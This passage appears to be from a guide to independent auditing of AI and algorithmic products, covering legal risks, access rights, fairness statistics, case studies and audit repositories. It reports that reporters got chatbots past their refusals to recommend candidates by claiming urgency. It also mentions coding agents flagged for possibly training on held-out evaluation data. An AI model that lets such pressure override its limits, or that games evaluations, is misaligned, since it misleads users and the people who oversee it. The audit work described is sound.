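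The method also works on AI products. Before the 2026 midterms, researchers for States United's study *AI and Elections* gave one Google account the browsing history of an election sceptic and asked Google's AI common voter questions.

A sock puppet's realism is limited by its script. Real people have years of history, hesitate over posts and change their minds. An account that behaves mechanically may trigger bot detection or be shown an unusual feed. Auditors can learn from the results what could happen to a user who resembles the sock puppet, but not how many such users exist.

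An easier alternative is to describe the user in the conversation. NPR's reporters gave five chatbots three personas: a liberal and an independent voter in Brooklyn, and a conservative in western New York. According to Bot Mutiny, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. The reporters got around most refusals by saying that the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. A script that asked each question once would have recorded only the initial refusals.

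OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if the result is treated as a measure of how often voters get such responses, but it doesn't affect NPR's narrower finding that the refusals were easy to get around.

### Data donated by users

Real users can install a browser extension that records what a product shows them, or download their own data and give it to the auditor. These records show genuine, personalised use, which neither an API nor a sock puppet can supply. In 2021, Mozilla reported on a project in which more than 37,000 people installed an extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos they reported.

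Volunteers aren't a random sample of users, and in Mozilla's project they reported only the bad videos. The 71% therefore isn't the share of recommendations that people regret. Donated data can also include messages or posts from other people, who haven't agreed to take part.

The company can also stop the project. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install an extension, Ad Observer, that copied the political adverts they saw on Facebook. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021 and said its agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to protect privacy. The commission publicly disputed this, saying the agreement didn't prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

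### Public-records requests

When a government uses an AI product, freedom-of-information laws may entitle outsiders to the government's records about it. An auditor who files a written request may receive contracts, manuals, internal evaluations or, most usefully, the system's real decisions. ProPublica used this method to get two years of criminal risk scores, covering more than 18,000 people, from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. It then matched the scores with public criminal records to see who was later charged with a new crime.

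ProPublica used scores given to real defendants, so nobody could object that the test was artificial. But it had to match people by name and date of birth, and it found errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases it checked. Public records requests can also take months, and agencies may withhold documents as trade secrets. Auditors can't use these requests to study private employers or social media companies unless a public body holds records about them.

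### Terms of service and computer-intrusion law

Most online products have terms of service, the contract that users accept when they open an account. The terms often forbid scraping, automated queries and false identities, which are methods an uninvited auditor needs. A company that discovers a violation can close the account, which may end the audit, or sue for breach of contract.

In the United States, researchers also worried about criminal charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If a website's terms define what is authorised, a researcher who opens a fake account may be committing a crime. In 2016, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who had helped develop the idea of auditing platforms, challenged the law in court. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, joined them.

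Wilson and Mislove wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fictitious applicants and vacancies. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Because this made their plan lawful under the act, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research.

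Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, but the Supreme Court narrowed the act a year later. In *Van Buren v. United States*, it held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. The court left open whether a contract alone can make part of a computer off limits, or whether that requires a technical barrier such as a password.

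Contract law remains a risk even when the intrusion law doesn't apply. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court found in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably didn't violate the intrusion law. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ, a data analytics company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. An auditor faces the least legal risk when collecting pages that anyone can see without an account.

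### Lawsuits against researchers

The best-known lawsuit of this kind is *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The centre, a nonprofit, had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on X, formerly Twitter. In July 2023, X sued, alleging that the centre had scraped the site in breach of its terms and had gained improper access to a commercial tool for analysing posts. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars for advertising revenue it said it had lost because of the reports. It didn't sue for defamation, which would have put the truth of the reports at issue.

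Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X was suing to punish the centre for its speech, and applied a California law against such lawsuits. On the scraping claim, he held that X couldn't use contract law to recover the losses it described, because they came from how advertisers reacted to the reports. X appealed.

The decision is encouraging for auditors, but it doesn't establish a right to scrape. A company that could show direct damage from scraping, such as overloaded servers, would have a stronger contract claim. Many states also offer weaker protection against such lawsuits than California does, and even a successful defence costs money.

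Researchers can face pressure from governments too. In December 2025, the US State Department accused five Europeans, including the centre's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, of pressing American platforms to censor speech, and announced visa bans on them. Ahmed, who lives lawfully in the United States, sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

### Technical locks and personal data

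Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Library of Congress considers temporary exemptions every three years, and one existing exemption covers good-faith security research. In 2024, researchers asked for a similar exemption for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs, and the Library refused. The Copyright Office wasn't persuaded that section 1201 was causing the problem, because most of the obstacles researchers described came from terms of service and account suspensions.

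The section could still affect auditors who scrape. In late 2025, Reddit and Google separately sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, arguing that it had illegally bypassed systems designed to keep bots out of Google's results. If courts accept the argument, it could also apply to a researcher who evades the same systems.

Privacy law protects the people whose data the auditor collects. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a public post with a name attached is still personal data. The auditor needs a legal basis for collecting it and should collect no more than the study requires. Data about political opinions, health or ethnicity have extra protection. The law makes some allowances for research and journalism, but the details vary between countries.

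Auditors who publish evidence for others to check can break the law if they don't first remove identifying details. The nonprofit EU DisinfoLab studied the Twitter accounts that had discussed a French political scandal in 2018. To answer its critics, it released the raw data, including files that sorted named users by their politics. In 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined the organisation €2,700 and one of its researchers €1,200.

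The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws often exempt information that is already public. Illinois's biometric privacy law, however, requires private organisations to get consent before collecting measurements of a person's face, which could affect an audit of face analysis.

### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a promise that a company won't punish researchers who follow certain rules. Software companies have long made such promises to people who look for security flaws, and often pay them for what they find. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research.

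Bias in a chatbot isn't a security flaw, which is a problem for ethics auditors. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council made this point at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). He wanted the law to explicitly protect tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs, and said that real cases of researchers abandoning work out of fear would help persuade lawmakers. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues had already identified access and legal immunity as privileges that a well-designed audit system could give its auditors.

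In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers two safe harbours, and more than 350 researchers and others supported the proposal in an open letter. In the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing problems. In the technical one, it promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To prevent abuse, an independent body such as a university could check who qualifies, so that the company can't exclude its critics.

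Auditors need protection from account suspension as well as a promise not to sue, because tests for harmful behaviour look like misuse. An auditor who asks a chatbot for racist text a thousand times may trigger the same automated suspension as someone who wants to publish it.

OpenAI partly adopted the idea after seeing an early draft of the proposal, extending its existing promise to cover academic research on model safety. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. These promises are voluntary, and a company can define "good faith" narrowly or change its policy. A developer's promise also doesn't bind an employer that uses the model in its own hiring tool.

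### A legal right to data under Article 40

The European Union goes further by giving some researchers a right to data. Its Digital Services Act sets special duties for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the act creates two routes for researchers, which differ in the data they cover and in who grants access.

Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts and their view counts. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, apply directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections.

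Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could include the results of a platform's experiments with its recommendation system. To get this data, a researcher applies to the national regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland for the big American companies. The researcher must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the researcher becomes a "vetted researcher" for that project and the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

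This second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Regulators have up to 80 working days to decide on a complete application, so an applicant who filed that day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and longer for the data. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer still wrote that requests would become more common. They note that nothing in Article 40(4) rules out a request for source code, although the law doesn't mention code by name.

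The public-data route has operated for longer, but platforms have often made it difficult to use. In October 2025, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were breaking the law because their procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

Article 40 would cover only some audits even if it worked perfectly. Hiring tools and criminal risk scores aren't very large online platforms, and most journalists don't belong to research organisations. Non-EU researchers can apply, but only to study risks within the EU.

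### The €120 million fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. Of that, €40 million was for denying researchers access to public data. The rest was for selling blue "verified" checkmarks in a way that deceived users and for keeping an inadequate public archive of adverts.

The Commission objected that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. In the EU, then, a very large platform can't use its terms to keep qualified researchers away from public data. In the United States, by contrast, an auditor may escape criminal liability for the same scraping but can still face a contract claim.

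The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing its data access and its advert archive. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

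## Turning test results into findings

Testing gives the auditor a table of inputs and the product's outputs, such as applicants' scores or a chatbot's answers. To turn the table into a claim about the product, the auditor marks each output as pass or fail, or as right or wrong, and compares the marks between groups of people. The auditor then has to work out whether chance could explain any difference.

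### Error rates for each group

An impact ratio compares how often groups pass, whether or not the tool judged anyone correctly. If the truth later comes out, an auditor can count mistakes as well. Suppose a welfare office uses a tool to flag possible fraud among 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom really have committed fraud. The tool flags 80 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 honest claimants. The auditor can calculate:

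- The false positive rate, which is the share of honest people whom the tool flags (90 of 900, or 10%). The harm falls on innocent people, who face an investigation and may lose their payments in the meantime.
- The false negative rate, which is the share of fraudsters whom the tool misses (20 of 100, or 20%). Here the public bears the cost. If a tool selects people for something good, such as extra medical care, a false negative is someone who needed help and didn't get it.
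- The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who really committed fraud (80 of 170, or 47%). A low value is harmful when officials trust the flags too much. An investigator who treated every flag here as proof would be wrong more often than right.

The auditor calculates each figure for every group. In a second group of 1,000 claimants with only 20 fraudsters, the same two error rates would produce 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, a positive predictive value of 14%. If fraud is more common in one group than another, a tool that makes both kinds of error can't equalise all three measures, so the auditor has to say which harm matters most.

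Error rates also depend on how the customer sets up the product. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software that UK police use to look up unknown faces in a national database. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in another 3,914, where any match was false.

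The software gives each match a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold that a match has to reach. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false matches but missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the database, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones. At 0.8, it returned a false match in 5.5% of searches for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the false match rate at that threshold was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

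The National Physical Laboratory notes that a false match directly affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the police's image. Officers review the matches before acting on them, but the test didn't measure how many errors they catch.

The choice of settings can be contentious. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says the police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. An audit of either product would need to report the threshold the police actually use.

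### How much of a gap could be luck

Suppose 100 of 200 men (50%) and 19 of 50 women (38%) pass a hiring test. The impact ratio is 0.76, which is below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But if one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the test would have met the rule.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would include the true ratio about 95% of the time. If *a* of *n* women and *b* of *m* men pass, a standard formula for the interval is:

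$$\frac{a/n}{b/m} \times e^{\pm 1.96 \times SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{m}}$$

SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, which measures how much that logarithm would vary from sample to sample. In the example, it is the square root of 1/19 − 1/50 + 1/100 − 1/200, or about 0.194. The auditor then calculates *e* to the power of 1.96 × 0.194, which is about 1.46. Dividing 0.76 by this number gives the lower end of the interval, 0.52, and multiplying gives the upper end, 1.11.

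The test results are consistent with the tool passing women at about half the rate of men, or slightly more often than men. The auditor can report that the observed ratio was below 0.8, but the results are inconclusive about whether the tool disadvantages women or treats them fairly.

With twenty times as many applicants and the same pass rates (2,000 of 4,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women), the interval narrows to between 0.70 and 0.83. The auditor can now say that the tool passes women less often than men, and that luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the interval still includes values above 0.8, so the auditor can't be confident that the ratio would stay below the four-fifths line with new applicants. At these pass rates, the audit would need about 2,750 women and 11,000 men for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

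US regulators' guidance sets a weaker standard than this. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual test for adverse impact has two parts: the observed ratio must be below 0.8, and the gap between the two pass rates must be at least 1.96 times its standard error. The gap is 1.5 standard errors in the small example and 6.8 in the large one. The large example therefore counts as adverse impact even though its interval reaches 0.83, because the second part checks only whether the pass rates differ.

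A significance test can miss large gaps when a tool has few applicants. If 50 women and 200 men apply and half the men pass, the test finds adverse impact only if 17 or fewer women pass, which puts the women's pass rate at no more than 68% of the men's. An auditor who reports "no significant adverse impact" should also say how large a gap had to be for the test to detect it.

The interval matters only for claims that go beyond the people tested. A claim that these 50 women passed at 0.76 times the rate of these 200 men has no sampling error. The interval can't correct for a poor sample, such as applicants whom the company picked to make its tool look good.

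### Chatbots that change their answers

The formula assumes that each result is independent of the others. Chatbot answers often aren't, because an auditor may ask the same question several times. Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions five times each, and 80% of the 500 answers are right. If all 500 were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. If the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same question, the auditor would have only 100 independent results, and the margin would be 7.8 points.

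Most chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes, so the auditor can calculate an average score for each question and base the margin of error on how much those 100 averages vary. The police face search has a similar problem. The 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database came from only 401 volunteers, 60 of them Black women, so the 9.9% rate is less certain than it would be if each search had been for a different person.

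Repeating questions also reveals errors that a single attempt would miss. If a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline one time in five, an auditor who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing the error, while one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. The audit should report both how often answers were wrong and how many questions got at least one wrong answer, because a product used by millions of people will produce its rarer mistakes many times a day.

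### Testing many groups at once

At the usual 5% significance level, a fair tool has a 5% chance of failing any single comparison by luck. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. An auditor who publishes only the worst result, without saying how many comparisons they made, could make almost any product look biased.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 of them each one has to meet a 0.25% threshold. This makes real differences easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to no more than 5% of the reported findings on average.

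Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 job positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. Of these, 136 (17.6%) failed without a correction for multiple testing, and 82 (10.6%) failed with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They treat the lower figure as their main result but argue that the higher one may matter just as much to regulators, who can choose which employers to investigate. An auditor testing a single position needs a correction if they picked it because its figures looked bad, but not if they chose it in advance.

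### When the auditor has to guess who belongs to which group

Many products don't record people's race or gender, so auditors sometimes guess them from names, addresses or photos. Wrong guesses mix the groups, which usually makes their results look more alike. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, 50% of men and 38% of women pass, and the auditor mislabels one in five of each. Those labeled men will pass at a rate of 47.6% and those labeled women at 40.4%, so the ratio will appear to be 0.85 instead of 0.76, and the tool will seem to meet the four-fifths rule.

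When an auditor guesses applicants' gender from their names, wrong guesses can distort the ratio, and a larger sample only makes the wrong ratio more precise. If the auditor knows the true gender of some applicants, they can measure how often the guesses are wrong and adjust the result. The adjustment is harder if the errors are related to the outcome, for example if the auditor more often misreads the names of women who fail.

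Auditors can instead use only the demographic data people report about themselves, but this leaves gaps. Bommasani and colleagues did this, although 62% of the applicants in their data hadn't identified themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They think this made them undercount the problem, partly because they excluded any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. That is plausible for the number of people affected, but the rates could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

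### When each test depends on the last

An auditor who notices a few bad answers about housing law will probably ask more questions on that topic, and may stop once the evidence looks strong. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it invalidates an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the auditor planned the tests in advance. An auditor who recalculates the result after every answer will eventually get a significant result if they keep going, even if nothing is wrong with the product.

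In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) define a failure mode as a group of cases on which the product performs below a set standard and which makes up at least a certain share of all cases (5% in their experiments). The auditor looks for such a group by betting against the product.

The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Before each test, the auditor chooses a group of cases and bets that the product will do badly on it, then tests the product on a random case from that group. Suppose the standard is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets as if the product's accuracy on the group were only 60%:

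- A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.67.
- A right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.71.

If the product is right exactly 85% of the time, the auditor's money stays the same on average. If the product is right more often, the auditor loses money on average. When the product meets the standard in every group, the auditor can't expect to gain money by switching groups or choosing when to stop, because no individual bet makes money on average.

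If the product has no failure mode, the chance that the auditor's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, by a mathematical result called Ville's inequality. An auditor who reports a failure only after reaching $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, no matter when testing stops. If the product's accuracy on the chosen group is 60%, the money grows by about 20% per question and reaches $20 after roughly 16 questions.

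Zhou and colleagues also developed versions in which the auditor adjusts the assumed accuracy along the way, or saves some of the money for later bets in case it takes a while to find a weak group. A version that did both was the best at finding failures.

Showing that a product has passed is harder. The auditor has to set a budget in advance, such as 40 questions, because the next question could always reveal a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, no test with a 5% error limit can have more than a 5% chance of correctly declaring a pass. Once the budget runs out, the auditor starts a second bet, this time that the product will do well on the groups the auditor still chooses to test. The product passes if this bet reaches $20.

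A pass means only that this auditor had not identified a failing group when its budget ran out. It is evidence that no such group exists only if the budget was large and the search method would eventually have found one if it existed.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and a simulated product with a weakness in chemistry. The worst version answered between 25% and 40% of chemistry questions correctly, against a standard of 85%. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 simulations per version, with up to 250 questions per simulation. Automated auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness much more often than those with a fixed plan, which often passed the faulty product. An auditor given the location of the weakness in advance could prove it in 15 to 25 questions. None of the methods reported a failure when the product had none.

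The second experiment used a real AI system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. Human experts had already labelled the notes, which gave 2,268 comparisons in 28 categories. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time, above the 83% standard that Zhou and colleagues set. But it fell below that standard in 11 categories, with only 58% agreement in the worst. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the scores in advance.

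These results are encouraging, but software acted as the auditor in both experiments, and human auditors may find it difficult to follow the rules. The error limit depends on drawing each case at random from a large enough group. An auditor who writes the hardest questions they can may find a real fault that affects far fewer than 5% of cases.

### Hiring tools that pass on average

An overall average can hide unfair treatment, just as the 88% hid the weak categories. Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications that pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics supplied the data but couldn't veto the findings.

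Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, which meets the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule to individual jobs. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. Many of these positions were popular, and together they received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If pymetrics had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most successful group in each affected position, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people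 would have gone forward.

In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains that if a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, the average will look balanced. She says this is "roughly the pattern we found". But in the published figures, only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, compared with 82 for Black applicants, so the problem positions didn't simply cancel each other out. The figures suggest that the many positions with smaller gaps, or none, were also important in bringing the average closer to equality.

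The 2020 audit of pymetrics didn't detect this because it left out results for real applicants. The new figures also give reason to doubt that the company's own checks on those results caught every problem. However, Bommasani and colleagues counted every score above 0.5 as a pass, while some employers used other cut-offs.

New York City's bias audit law could allow the same mistake. It lets an auditor use a vendor's data from several employers, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's sample calculation appears to combine all the data. They recommend that auditors calculate a ratio for each position instead. This would make the results more relevant to applicants, but many positions would have too few applicants for a firm conclusion.

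Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States, so US employment rules may not apply to them.

The study also found that 10% of people who applied for four positions weren't recommended for any of them, a problem that no impact ratio would reveal. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to many employers using the same vendor, pymetrics, which reused each applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

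As a comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. But those researchers designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even separate employers would tend to reject the weakest. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor.

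### A health-care tool that predicted the wrong thing

A product can also pass because the auditor checks it against the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that helps US health systems find patients who need extra care. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

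The tool didn't use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, that care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only whether the predictions were equally accurate would have passed the tool.

But the programme was for patients with complex health needs, and cost is a poor measure of need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting it. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings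 also showed that Black patients were less healthy at the same score, so the finding didn't depend only on counting diagnoses.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

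These two figures are often misunderstood. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, attributes the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested that change separately by training new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. This improvement is still large, and it is a more realistic estimate of what a better target could achieve, because the simulation behind the first two figures used information about patients' illnesses that no tool would have in advance.

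Ragnedda and Ruiu are right that auditors who accept the company's choice of target can certify a tool that optimizes for the wrong goal. They want auditors to ask who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why the chosen measure is a good substitute for the real aim.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the tool's maker, the company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then easily found a better target, which combined predicted health with predicted cost and reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

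## What a public audit repository contains

The maker of the health-care tool could check the finding of racial bias because it had its own patient data. Most people who read an audit have no such data and can check only what the auditor publishes. Publication can allow three kinds of checking, which need different files:

- Recomputation means running the auditor's own analysis code on the auditor's own data to see whether the same numbers come out. It needs the product's raw outputs, the analysis code and a list of the exact software versions the code ran on. It can catch arithmetic errors, copying mistakes and figures that the auditor forgot to update.
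- Re-analysis means applying a different method to the auditor's data. It needs the raw outputs with one row for each test, because totals allow few alternative methods, and a data dictionary that explains every column. It can reveal that a finding depends on one debatable choice, such as the cut-off for a pass.
- A repeat audit means collecting new data from the live product with the earlier method. It needs the test inputs, the code that collected the answers, and a record of the dates, settings and product versions. It can show whether the product has changed since, or whether the first result was a fluke.

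Deployed products keep changing, so readers may be able to recompute an audit's results long after nobody can repeat the original test. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, includes its stored measurements in its release, so anyone can regenerate the tables and figures without querying a model. Taking the measurements again requires commercial models that may have changed. Readers can therefore check the published numbers against the stored measurements and use the code to repeat the study on newer models.

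Recomputation often fails. In *ReproBridge* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce results from released research code in 1,029 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got matching numbers in 805 of them. A match is valid only if the code actually produced the number, so a second AI system reviewed the matches and rejected 41 or 63, depending on which model did the reviewing. That left a success rate of 72% to 74%.

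Re-analysis changes the numbers more often than the conclusions. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used AI to re-analyse the data from 180 published studies. Where the AI produced a usable estimate, it reached the same conclusion as the original study 80% of the time but got nearly the same effect size only 24% of the time. Human researchers who re-analysed some of the same studies had similar results (83% and 28%). A competent critic who re-analyses an audit's data will probably also get a somewhat different figure.

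Tests of commercial models are the hardest to repeat. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 69 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's services and found only five fit to reproduce. None of the five was fully reproducible, though two seemed partly so. For one of the five, OpenAI had retired two of the three models used, including the main one, and the results from the third didn't match the published ones. That study also didn't list the software versions its code needed.

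### A folder layout for an audit of a résumé screener

Suppose an auditor tests a product that scores résumés from 0 to 100, and employers interview everyone who scores at least 70. The auditor writes 400 fictitious résumés and submits each one twice, once with a name that suggests a white applicant and once with a name that suggests a Black applicant. The product passes 200 of the "white" résumés (50%) and 164 of the "Black" ones (41%), an impact ratio of 0.82. The repository could look like this:

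| Folder or file | Contents | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| `README` and `claims.csv` | An overview, and a table linking every number in the report to the command that produces it | Whether each reported number has a source |
| `plan/` | The analysis plan, with dated amendments | Whether the auditor chose the groups, sample size and cut-off before seeing the results |
| `inputs/` | Both versions of all 400 résumés, and the reasons for choosing each name | Whether the versions differ only in the name, and whether the names also suggest age or class |
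| `collection/` | The program that submitted the résumés, with its settings | Whether the method matches the report, and whether it still works on the current product |
| `raw/` | For each of the 800 submissions, the exact text sent, the full response, the time and the product version | Whether any results are missing, and whether the product changed during the test |
| `data/` | A clean table with one row per submission, and the data dictionary | Whether the auditor dropped or altered any scores when cleaning the data |
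| `analysis/` | The analysis code and a list of exact software versions | Whether the data really give a ratio of 0.82 |
| `results/` | The tables and charts that the code produces | Whether they match the ones in the report |
| `LICENCE` | The terms on which others may use the files | Whether outsiders may copy, adapt and republish them |
| `CHECKSUMS` | A hash (a kind of fingerprint) for every file | Whether a downloaded copy is complete and unaltered |
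| `WITHHELD` | A list of what the auditor left out, why, and how to request it | Which findings an outsider has to take on trust |

The row for the impact ratio in `claims.csv` would give the page of the report, the value 0.82, the command that calculates it and the file where the result appears. An outsider could run the command and compare the result with the reported value.

The data dictionary can save outsiders a lot of time. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) quotes a government auditor as saying that "90% of the work" was figuring out what a dataset's tables and columns meant and how they fitted together. For the résumé audit, the dictionary should explain, for example, whether a blank score means that the product rejected the file or that the connection failed.

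The clean table should also record which two submissions belong to the same résumé. Suppose both versions passed in 150 cases, only the "white" version in 50 and only the "Black" version in 14. If an analyst treats the 800 submissions as separate, the gap of 9 percentage points is about 2.6 times its standard error. If the analyst instead compares the two versions of each résumé, the gap is 4.5 times its standard error, which is much stronger evidence that the name made a difference. An analyst can't make this comparison from the two totals alone.

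A log of every planned test lets readers check whether any results are missing. Rahman (2026) planned 720 calls to a language model for *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* and logged them all, so readers can see that the final data contain only 713. Without such a log, an auditor could leave out inconvenient answers without readers noticing.

None of these folders can prove that the scores in `raw/` came from the product. An auditor who invented the scores could still produce a repository in which every command works. To check the scores, an outsider would need a repeat audit or the company's own records of the submissions.

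### Linking claims to commands

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) provide an unusually complete example in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They studied how much results varied across 584 separate runs in which AI coding agents tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Their study isn't an ethics audit, but they faced many of the problems an auditor faces, including hosted models they didn't control and judgements about whether an output broke the rules.

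The repository's `VERIFY.md` lists each headline claim with the command that reproduces it. The `README` does the same for the tables and figures, and another check confirms that all the counts in the paper add up. The repository also lists the exact versions of the software libraries. Retraining some of the delivered programs from scratch gave scores within about 0.0002 of the recorded ones, whereas the differences between runs that the paper discusses are 0.01 or more.

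The repository also gives the authors' judgements, with a reason for each. Two automated checks flagged agents that might have broken the rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation. Claude then read the flagged code and drafted a verdict on each case, and the authors took responsibility for the verdicts. They counted one borderline case as compliant, but readers who disagree can remove it and see that the relevant result changes by only 0.0001. Ethics auditors should also publish their verdicts and reasons when they grade answers as misleading or harmful, since critics are likely to dispute the grades before the calculations.

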